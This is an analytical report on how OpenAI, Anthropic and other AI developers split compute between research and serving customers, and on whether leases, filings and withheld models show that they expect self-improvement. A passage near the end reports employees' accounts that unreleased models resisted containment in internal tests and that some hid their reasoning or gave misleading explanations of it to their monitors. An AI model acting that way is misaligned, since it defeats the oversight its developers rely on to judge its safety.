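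Research then took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the cloud bills it collected from press reports. The 2025 amounts assume an even split between research and serving, which is roughly what Epoch AI found.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute bill | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Research | $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
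| Research share | about 74% | about 50% |
| Chips at year end, in H100 equivalents | about 390,000 | about 1.7 million |

Spending on research rose by more than half, but the research share fell by a third because spending on serving users grew even faster, as it has to when a company has around a billion of them. A falling research share therefore doesn't mean that a developer has lost interest in research.

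The chip numbers are estimated from how much electricity the data centres can draw. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, which raises the total to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's cloud bill by typical rental prices and got 1.6 million.

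These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. With a full quarter added, serving would have taken 60% of the compute in 2025 instead of half. Anthropic's totals include the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them, so the two companies' research shares aren't strictly comparable.

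Epoch AI relied on reports by The Information for its figures on Anthropic. Late in 2025, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI counted as research compute. Its gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

That last step treats the whole cost of sales as inference, although it may have included other costs and left out the cost of serving free users. Anthropic has since reported compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion for 2025, about half a billion more than Epoch AI's two figures combined. Research accounted for between 56% and 63% of that total, depending on what the extra half billion paid for.

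### Two small developers

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so Epoch AI's figures for them are more reliable. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
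| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research as a share of the two | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

The less a company sold, the larger the share of its compute that went to research. We'd expect this if research is mainly a cost of entering the market. Suppose any developer needs $200 million of research compute a year to have a model worth selling. If it uses $10 million of compute to serve customers, its research share is 95%. If it later finds enough customers to use $200 million, that share falls to 50%, even though its research budget and its view of the future haven't changed.

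Over a full year, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on research as MiniMax and about 11 times as much as Z.ai.

### What Anthropic filed

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments give the best available accounts for a frontier developer. The table, in billions of dollars, draws on Sacra's summary. The first-quarter compute figure is the first-half total of $8.945 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter bill.

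| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.33 | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.2 | 18.8 | $1.77 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned from customers. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned twice as much as it spent.

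These totals don't show the research share, because the compute line includes both serving customers and research. The table would look the same if Anthropic had used $2 billion of its third-quarter compute for customers and $8 billion for research, or the other way round. Revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show the research share either, because it rises if customers pay more, if serving them gets cheaper or if the company cuts its research.

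Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. That is 27% of its compute bill, which fits Downing's estimate of less than a third. At most 73% was left for research, and some of that probably went to other uses. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

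If serving took about 37% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, compute moved towards research while the company's models were speeding up its research. The expectation explanation predicts this shift. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure comes from press reports and the 2026 figure from the filing.

But customers don't seem to have lost out. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic's cost of serving them rose 135% in a year, from about $1.0 billion, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Serving cost about 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. Serving could therefore take a smaller share of the chips even though customers were buying far more.

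The 15 cents also means that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar before its other costs. It could have charged less and served more people if it had taken chips from research. A developer that values research very highly would refuse to do that, but so would one with a popular product and no spare chips.

### How growth raises the research share

A fast-growing developer has an ordinary reason to use most of its compute for research, because this year's research produces the models that it will sell next year. Suppose a developer follows Epoch AI's rule of thumb and spends as much compute on making a model as on serving it, but does the research a year earlier. If its total compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

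research share = g/(1 + g)

| Yearly growth in compute | Research share |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Doubling | 67% |
| Tripling | 75% |
| Quadrupling | 80% |

For example, a developer with 4 units of compute uses 1 for customers and 3 for research. The next year it has 12 units and uses 3 to serve the new model and 9 for research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times its bill for the same period a year earlier. A research share of 73% is therefore no higher than we would expect under this rule from a company with no interest in self-improvement.

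If growth slowed from tripling to doubling, the research share would eventually fall from 75% to 67%, although research compute would still double every year. The rule is rough, since nobody can forecast next year's demand so precisely, but it suggests that a high research share partly reflects expected sales.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

We can now compare Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario with estimates for real companies.

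| Share of compute used to serve customers | *AI 2027* forecast | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | about 26% | |
| 2025 | | about 50% | about 37% |
| 2026 | 28% | | 27% (first half) |
| Last quarter of 2027 | 13% | | |

The forecast was fairly accurate for Anthropic in 2026, but it describes the developer with the most compute, which at the end of 2025 was probably OpenAI. OpenAI's serving share nearly doubled in 2025, while the forecast predicted a gradual decline. The forecast also counts chips, while most of these estimates count dollars, and Anthropic's mix of chips may be cheaper than OpenAI's.

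Customers have also received more compute than the scenario seems to allow. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100 equivalents, already more than two-fifths of the 2 million that customers get in the scenario two years later.

Total compute looks closer to the forecast. If 2 million H100 equivalents are 13% of the leading developer's compute in late 2027, its total is about 15 million. OpenAI internally projects that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would have 11 million H100 equivalents with its present mix of chips, and more with better chips.

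Anthropic's serving share fell in 2026, but serving was also becoming much cheaper, which could have lowered the share without any change in how much the company values research. A better test will come in 2027, when automated research halves the serving share in the scenario.

### How fast the supply of chips grows

The supply of new chips determines how far developers can expand research without taking chips from customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents, including chips that had been sold but not yet installed. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in the same year.

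A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if world spending on chips and data centres more than doubled each year, and that spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

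For now, then, the two companies can get more chips for research by outbidding others, without taking any from their own customers. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and it considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. In the 8-unit model, a 30% rise in rent adds about 7% to the price customers pay.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

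Anthropic rents some of its chips from competitors. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of the newer Colossus 2. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had built Colossus 1 for its own models. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's rent covered only Colossus 1, it would be paying $5.70 per H100 equivalent per hour. If the rent also covered 200,000 H100 equivalents in Colossus 2, it would be paying $3.40. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic typically paid about $1.95 in 2024, and suspects that SpaceX is charging a large premium.

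A developer certain that compute would decide a single winner should be very reluctant to sign such a lease, because it loses chips and a rival gains them. Suppose SpaceX valued winning at $5 trillion. A year's rent would cover its expected loss only if the lease lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.3 percentage points. If compute were decisive, leasing half of its chips to a stronger competitor would surely lower that chance by more. So SpaceX probably values winning at much less than $5 trillion, doubts that these chips matter much to who wins, or thinks Anthropic would have found other chips anyway.

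SpaceX could also have believed that the rent would help it catch up later. If a new H100 equivalent costs $40,000 including its share of the building (an assumed figure), $15 billion in rent would buy 375,000 of them. SpaceX could give up its older chips for a year and then own more chips, including newer ones. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what xAI was using at the end of 2025. This strategy only makes sense for a company that expects the race to last several years rather than months.

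The ordinary reasons for the lease are simpler. Idle chips earn nothing, so SpaceX had good reason to find a tenant if xAI's own models didn't keep Colossus 1 busy. SpaceX was also about to sell shares, and a large, steady income makes shares easier to sell. Morningstar's article argues that SpaceX could earn back its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt at Colossus 2. That cost almost certainly excludes the chips, because a megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and $2.7 million would be only about $5,600 for each chip and its share of the building. The true payback period is much longer, but the lease is still a very good source of cash.

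SpaceX went on to rent out more computing power. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The first lease would come to only about $55 billion over that period. These deals look more like a decision to enter the rental business than a way to get rid of unwanted chips, which might have explained a single lease.

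Customer demand easily explains why Anthropic signed the first lease. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* counts five major outages on Anthropic's platform in March 2026, two months before the lease. The company's annualised revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, and it needed chips that were already running.

### Google's supply to its rivals

Google is a stronger case than SpaceX because it has the most compute of any company and one of the best AI laboratories. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could use about 1.6 million of these. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini.

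Anthropic is one of those outside customers, and Epoch AI doesn't count the capacity Anthropic rents as available to DeepMind. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, and has a separate agreement to lease Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Dina says that under Broadcom's $63 billion lease with Anthropic, banks and the investment firm Blackstone fund a new company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027, and that Broadcom covers the losses if Anthropic defaults.

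Google also signed a cloud deal with OpenAI in 2025 and one with Meta, so it is renting chips to several of DeepMind's main rivals. It rents capacity from another rival, SpaceX.

Google's stake in Anthropic can't fully explain why it supplies Anthropic with chips if Google expects a single winner. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic, and renting chips to Anthropic moved a $5 trillion prize from Google to Anthropic. Google would lose $5 trillion and get back $500 billion. A stake of that size is more useful as a hedge if Google might lose anyway, or as an investment if several developers succeed.

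A supplier could also plan to take its chips back when self-improvement begins. Anthropic has warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini. But many of Anthropic's contracts last for years, some for as long as 20, and a supplier that expected a decisive race before 2030 would want shorter contracts.

The leases are good evidence that neither SpaceX nor Google is acting as if compute will soon decide a single winner. They are weaker evidence about whether either company expects self-improvement. A company could expect AI to transform research but believe that several developers will reach that point together, and so see little reason not to rent out its chips.

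### Anthropic's short-term compute

Anthropic's bill for compute rose 78% in the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue rose 47%. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term commitments. According to the filing, as Dina quotes it, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

It doesn't say how much more, but the accounts suggest a premium of about 50%. Compute rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Without such a premium, Anthropic would have paid $3.3 billion for the short-term compute, and compute would have stayed at 48% of revenue.

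The extra cost is only part of the reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, although *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives it as the reason. Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations in the third quarter, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing costs explain a smaller share of the $23.3 billion net loss. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes that loss largely to computing costs, but Sacra's breakdown shows that $21.9 billion of it was a non-cash change in the value of notes and other financing.

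Anthropic evidently preferred paying a large premium for these chips to waiting. It could have wanted them to serve customers. At 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have been very profitable even at double the usual rent. A company with no interest in self-improvement would therefore also have paid the premium if customers were waiting.

But the growth in sales looks too small to account for most of the increase. If Anthropic still spent 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving, its serving costs rose from about $1.7 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, which explains $0.8 billion of the $4.3 billion increase. Price cuts and costlier chips would have raised serving's share of revenue, because customers got more tokens per dollar and each token cost more to produce. But even if that share had doubled to 30 cents per dollar in the third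 quarter, about $0.9 billion of the increase would remain unexplained.

So research probably received a good part of the new compute, and most of it if the 15-cent figure is right. The motive is less clear. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weak third quarter to the practical quality of its models and says that people disliked several versions of Opus. A developer in that position would pay a premium for research chips just to win its customers back.

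Anthropic says it can replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. If it keeps renting at a premium after they open, that will strengthen the case that it urgently needs the compute for research.

### Commitments that run to 2045

In early November 2026, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, most of it for computing. About $447.5 billion falls before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A week later, another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

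The near-term part of the sum doesn't need an extraordinary belief to justify it, though the total is so large that it seems to need one. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026. To maintain the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need revenue of $120 billion over that year. Its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July. Demand has been growing across the market too. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August.

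Payments in the 2030s and 2040s are harder to interpret. A developer that expected to win everything by 2030 might agree to them without much thought, since it could easily pay if it won and its creditors would bear much of the loss if it didn't. But such a developer would have little reason to want compute in 2040 in particular. The length of the contracts probably depends more on the suppliers, who need years of rent to pay for buildings and power.

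Signing long-term contracts for computing power changes a developer's incentives. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its original prospectus. But at the end of September, its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future spending. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) argues that a company with so much fixed capacity has to fill it, subsidise it or take the loss.

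A company can fill its chips with research, but research doesn't bring in the money to pay for them. Anthropic told investors that it has to grow its customer base and revenue quickly to meet its commitments. Kahn reports that it has also been offering large customers lower token prices if they agree to a minimum spend over several years. Anthropic would be giving up revenue now for sales in later years, which a company indifferent to customers would be unlikely to do.

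However, Anthropic isn't short of money at the moment. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion when it filed, so revenue from customers has covered most of its costs so far, including research. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near future.

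These reserves make Anthropic's decision to keep selling more informative about what it expects. It could pay its staff and meet all its compute commitments for the coming year without any customers. If it were sure that a year of research on every available chip would bring a decisive lead, it could afford to stop serving customers and try. This would be an enormous risk, because $131 billion covers less than a third of the commitments due before 2031.

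## Models withheld, delayed or rationed

In 2026, Anthropic kept serving customers but withheld its best model from nearly all of them for two months. On 7 April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled security researchers. Only organisations Anthropic had approved could use the model.

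### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus, the company's best model on general sale. If cached input cost the usual tenth of the input rate, the long working session in the earlier example would have cost $50 on Mythos Preview and $10 on Opus. But Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations.

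| Date (2026) | What happened | Price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get access | $25 / $125 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale; approved organisations get Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| Mid-June to 1 July | Anthropic suspends access to both on US government orders | |
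| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes on general sale; Mythos 5.1 stays restricted | $10 / $50 (Fable) |
| By December | Fable 5.2 is on general sale; Mythos 5.2 stays restricted | $8 / $40 |

The public got a model as good as Mythos Preview 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 105 days after its internal use began. That model, Fable 5, is newer, and Anthropic describes it as comparable or somewhat stronger. The improvement over models already available mattered to customers. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models.

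The Trump administration forced the interruption in June by imposing export controls on the models, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 two weeks later, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### The security explanation

Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same ability, so the company gave defenders a head start.

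Other organisations' experience supports this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through most of 2025. In April 2026, after it got access to the model, it fixed 423. Willison quotes Mozilla's explanation, which credits both better models and its own better methods for directing them and filtering the results. He also cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that supported Anthropic's claims about the model's skill.

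The decision was still discretionary. Anthropic's system card says that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. A sceptic could also find the timing of the general release suspicious. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. Fable 5 went on sale seven days later. Fortune (2026) noted that this was just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale.

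But the safeguards at launch were crude, which fits a company in a hurry to sell. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests, redirected anything that looked like hacking and most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. If it had wanted an excuse to keep the model to itself, it could have waited for more precise ones.

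### Thompson's other reasons

Ben Thompson of Stratechery compared Anthropic's warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, while noting that in the story the wolf does come. He supported using Mythos to fix software, but thought Anthropic had other reasons to restrict it, including a shortage of computing power, the partners' ability to pay and protection from distillation.

A shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation for the delay. Users were already complaining that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save compute. According to the model-hosting company WaveSpeed, a leaked draft of the announcement called the new model very expensive to run and said Anthropic would make it much more efficient before a general release. When Fable 5 arrived, its price was 60% lower. Anthropic had also just rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. By June it therefore had new safeguards,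 more chips and probably a model that was cheaper to run, so we can't tell from the release date which of these it had been waiting for.

Ability to pay is a weaker explanation. The free usage was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter, but it covered a lot of work for a programme with so few members. Anthropic also chose members based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company looking for the highest bidders would have included more banks and law firms and fewer maintainers of free software.

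Restricting the model made distillation harder, because a competitor couldn't get in by creating thousands of fake accounts. But Google and Microsoft, which train models of their own, were among the first partners. Anthropic may have trusted its contracts with them, since both are easy to identify and sue. Fable 5 instead relies on a classifier that passes suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it worries that a copy of Fable's abilities could reach the public without safeguards, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to prevent distillation.

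The current prices help separate these reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and both start at $8 and $40. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved security teams and life scientists can buy Mythos, which answers the questions that Fable's safeguards block. A chip shortage can't explain the difference in access, because a token takes about the same computing power on either, and ability to pay can't explain it because the starting prices are the same. Anthropic may have had several motives in April, but this makes it hard to believe that security was only a pretext.

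### Whether research got the chips

Anthropic used Mythos Preview for research while most customers couldn't buy it. According to an Anthropic risk report, the company used the model heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work. Gwern Branwen had predicted a similar use for o1, with an expensive model producing training data for its successor. The report doesn't state how many chips Anthropic used for this work, or whether they would otherwise have served customers.

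At the time, Anthropic didn't think the model was about to set off rapid self-improvement. In the system card, it attributed the model's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident in its conclusions about automated research than for any earlier model. In June, after extensive internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. A developer that believed this might still value research chips highly, but not because it expected the model to take over research within months.

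Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence that it protected its research budget. In the first half of 2026, serving customers made up only about 27% of its compute bill. Suppose the company had 100 chips, with 27 serving customers and most of the others doing research. Moving 10 research chips to customers could increase service by 37%. Anthropic was therefore short of capacity for customers partly because it kept chips for research.

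This still doesn't show that Anthropic expected self-improvement, since its fast growth could also explain such a large research share. We would need to know whether the company kept chips for research when customers would have paid more for them than they were worth to an ordinary commercial research programme.

Anthropic said in Fable 5's system card that it limited the model's use for AI research because it worried about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He argued that if the company wanted to slow self-improvement, it should stop using the model for that purpose and let everyone else have it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that the initially hidden limits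 strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour, as Goldman reported.

This restriction fits the expectation explanation better than any of Anthropic's others, because it concerns AI research directly and applies only to outsiders. But it frees hardly any chips, because it affects little traffic and Opus 4.8 now answers the requests that the safeguards catch. It may deny rivals a research tool, but it doesn't make ordinary service scarcer or more expensive.

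### Limits on Fable 5 subscriptions

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so a developer can't use the token price to reduce their demand. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in paid subscriptions until 22 June and then charge subscribers extra for it until there was enough capacity. The company said it would keep it included for longer if it could. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

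After the government suspension, Anthropic let subscribers use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, according to Noqta (2026). It then decided to include the model permanently in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July, with the same limit. Customers on the cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit, enough for five of the example sessions, and then had to pay by the token.

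Willison (2026) attributed the change to competition, since OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol and few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for an Anthropic subscription that left out the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve subscribers. The Decoder also gave competition as the likely reason, and described Sol as similar in performance to Fable 5 at a third of the cost.

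Anthropic gave these subscribers more access to its most expensive model while it was still struggling to meet demand. A developer interested only in self-improvement would have let them leave and used the chips that served them for research. Anthropic's decision fits Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's argument that competition makes developers sell their best systems. It also fits a developer wanting customers because it expects a single winner, so it counts only against the version of the claim in which customers no longer matter.

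### What OpenAI couldn't offer

OpenAI had a similar problem a year earlier. On 8 August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, Sam Altman promised to double ChatGPT Plus subscribers' usage limits once the rollout was complete (quoted in Willison 2025). Limits that last only until a rollout is complete suggest a temporary shortage or caution about a new system, and are weak evidence of how a company values research.

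Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity". He didn't name the models or say how much better they were. He was also making the case for spending trillions of dollars on data centres, which gave him a reason to emphasise the shortage.

Still, the explanation is plausible even if research doesn't compete for the chips. Suppose the better model needs ten times as much computing power per answer. Chips that could serve a million people with that model could serve ten million with GPT-5. Unless the million would pay ten times as much each, OpenAI would earn more from GPT-5.

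Altman also told reporters that most of the capacity OpenAI was building was for inference, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He said OpenAI would keep disappointing its customers if it didn't have enough data centres. This suggests OpenAI didn't plan to use most of its new chips for research, although inference also includes running AI research agents.

### How long models wait

Few developers say when their staff start using a new model, so we can't measure most gaps between internal use and sale exactly. The table gives three that we can estimate.

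| Model | Inside the company | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 or earlier | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |

The table measures each gap from a different starting point: the end of the main training for GPT-4, the start of widespread internal use for Mythos Preview, and the day OpenAI put new security restrictions on the model for Astra. Astra may have existed for months by then. The table therefore can't show whether gaps are getting longer or shorter. But a long delay doesn't require a belief in imminent self-improvement. GPT-4 was far from being able to do AI research by itself, and OpenAI spent the months before its release testing it and making it safer.

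Google's clearest case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improved the scheduling of its data centres. Google had been using that improvement for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Google was selling Gemini models during that time, so outsiders could buy the models but not the agent built on them. Companies often build tools for their own operations and never sell them, and the savings alone were a good reason to build this one.

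The gap in ability between a developer's internal and public models can also grow even if the delay in days does not. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they did a year earlier, as METR found, a 105-day delay leaves customers as far behind as a 210-day delay would have then. To see whether a developer is keeping more to itself, we would have to compare the abilities of its internal and public models on the same date, as well as the time between releases.

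### Stronger models inside the companies

By November 2026, that gap in ability had become large, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. There is also public evidence from Anthropic, where a mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

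Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations of it for the people and systems that monitor them. Employees disagreed about whether the problem could be solved. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

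Anonymous employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which would mean selling a dangerous model rather than keeping it for research. That is the opposite of what the claim about prices implies. The employees may not have known what executives intended, but they evidently didn't think their employers had lost interest in revenue.

A developer that keeps models internal for safety reasons could end up in the same position as one that does so because it expects recursive self-improvement or a single winner. It would use its best model for AI research and sell the public a weaker one, and the gap between them might grow as the research sped up. This could happen without the developer ever deciding that research was worth more than serving customers.

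A developer that withholds a model for fear of misuse can still let trusted staff use it, but one that fears the model might escape control should restrict internal use too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay held up research as well as sales, so a developer that wanted only to protect its research would have had no reason to accept it. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

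The safety explanation would be less convincing if a company called a model too dangerous to sell but let thousands of copies do AI research with little supervision. Mills's sources don't say how much research the unreleased models were doing. But they give safety as the reason, so their account is evidence that developers withhold models, not that they do so because they expect self-improvement.

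### Microsoft's order of priority

Microsoft shows how a company can put paying customers last without withholding a model. On its earnings call of 28 January, finance chief Amy Hood said that new GPUs go first to meet demand for Microsoft's own products, such as the Copilot assistants in Office and GitHub (Microsoft, 2026). They go next to research and development, including the work of AI specialists hired in recent years, and Azure, its cloud business, gets the remainder.

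The order slowed Azure's growth. The investor Tunguz reported that Azure grew 39% that quarter, while Hood said more than 40% was possible. If Azure's revenue had been $100 a year earlier, Microsoft would have earned $139 instead of more than $140. Hood expected the shortage to last until at least the end of the fiscal year.

Microsoft put its own products ahead of research, so its commercial interests are enough to explain how it allocated GPUs. The comparison is imperfect because Hood didn't say how many GPUs the researchers received or what they were trying to build. Some of the researchers may have been working towards self-improving AI.

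### When a gap would point to self-improvement

A shortage of chips explains a high price or a usage limit better than it explains a refusal to sell. In the 8-unit model, a developer with 3 units and no interest in research still sells all 3, at a higher price. Anthropic similarly sold Mythos Preview to a small group for five times the price of Opus. OpenAI could perhaps have done the same with the better models it had in August 2025. It may have had good reasons not to, since each launch takes staff time and testing, and a large model is inefficient to run for a few customers. But these reasons get weaker as the model gets better, because more customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

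Misuse doesn't fully explain a refusal to sell either, if the developer can check its customers. The strongest evidence that a developer withheld a model because it expected recursive self-improvement or a single winner would be if it kept the model for its researchers after outside testers had approved the safeguards, new data centres had opened, and approved customers had offered a high price. Even then, it might be protecting the model from distillation or using it to build products. Those motives would be less convincing if the developer used the model mostly for AI research and the gap in ability kept growing.

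The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Anthropic had a model that could help with such work by November 2026, so outsiders can measure from that date how long customers wait for a model with comparable mathematical ability. If they still can't buy one a year later, the important question will be whether Anthropic still lacks the safeguards or the chips to sell it.
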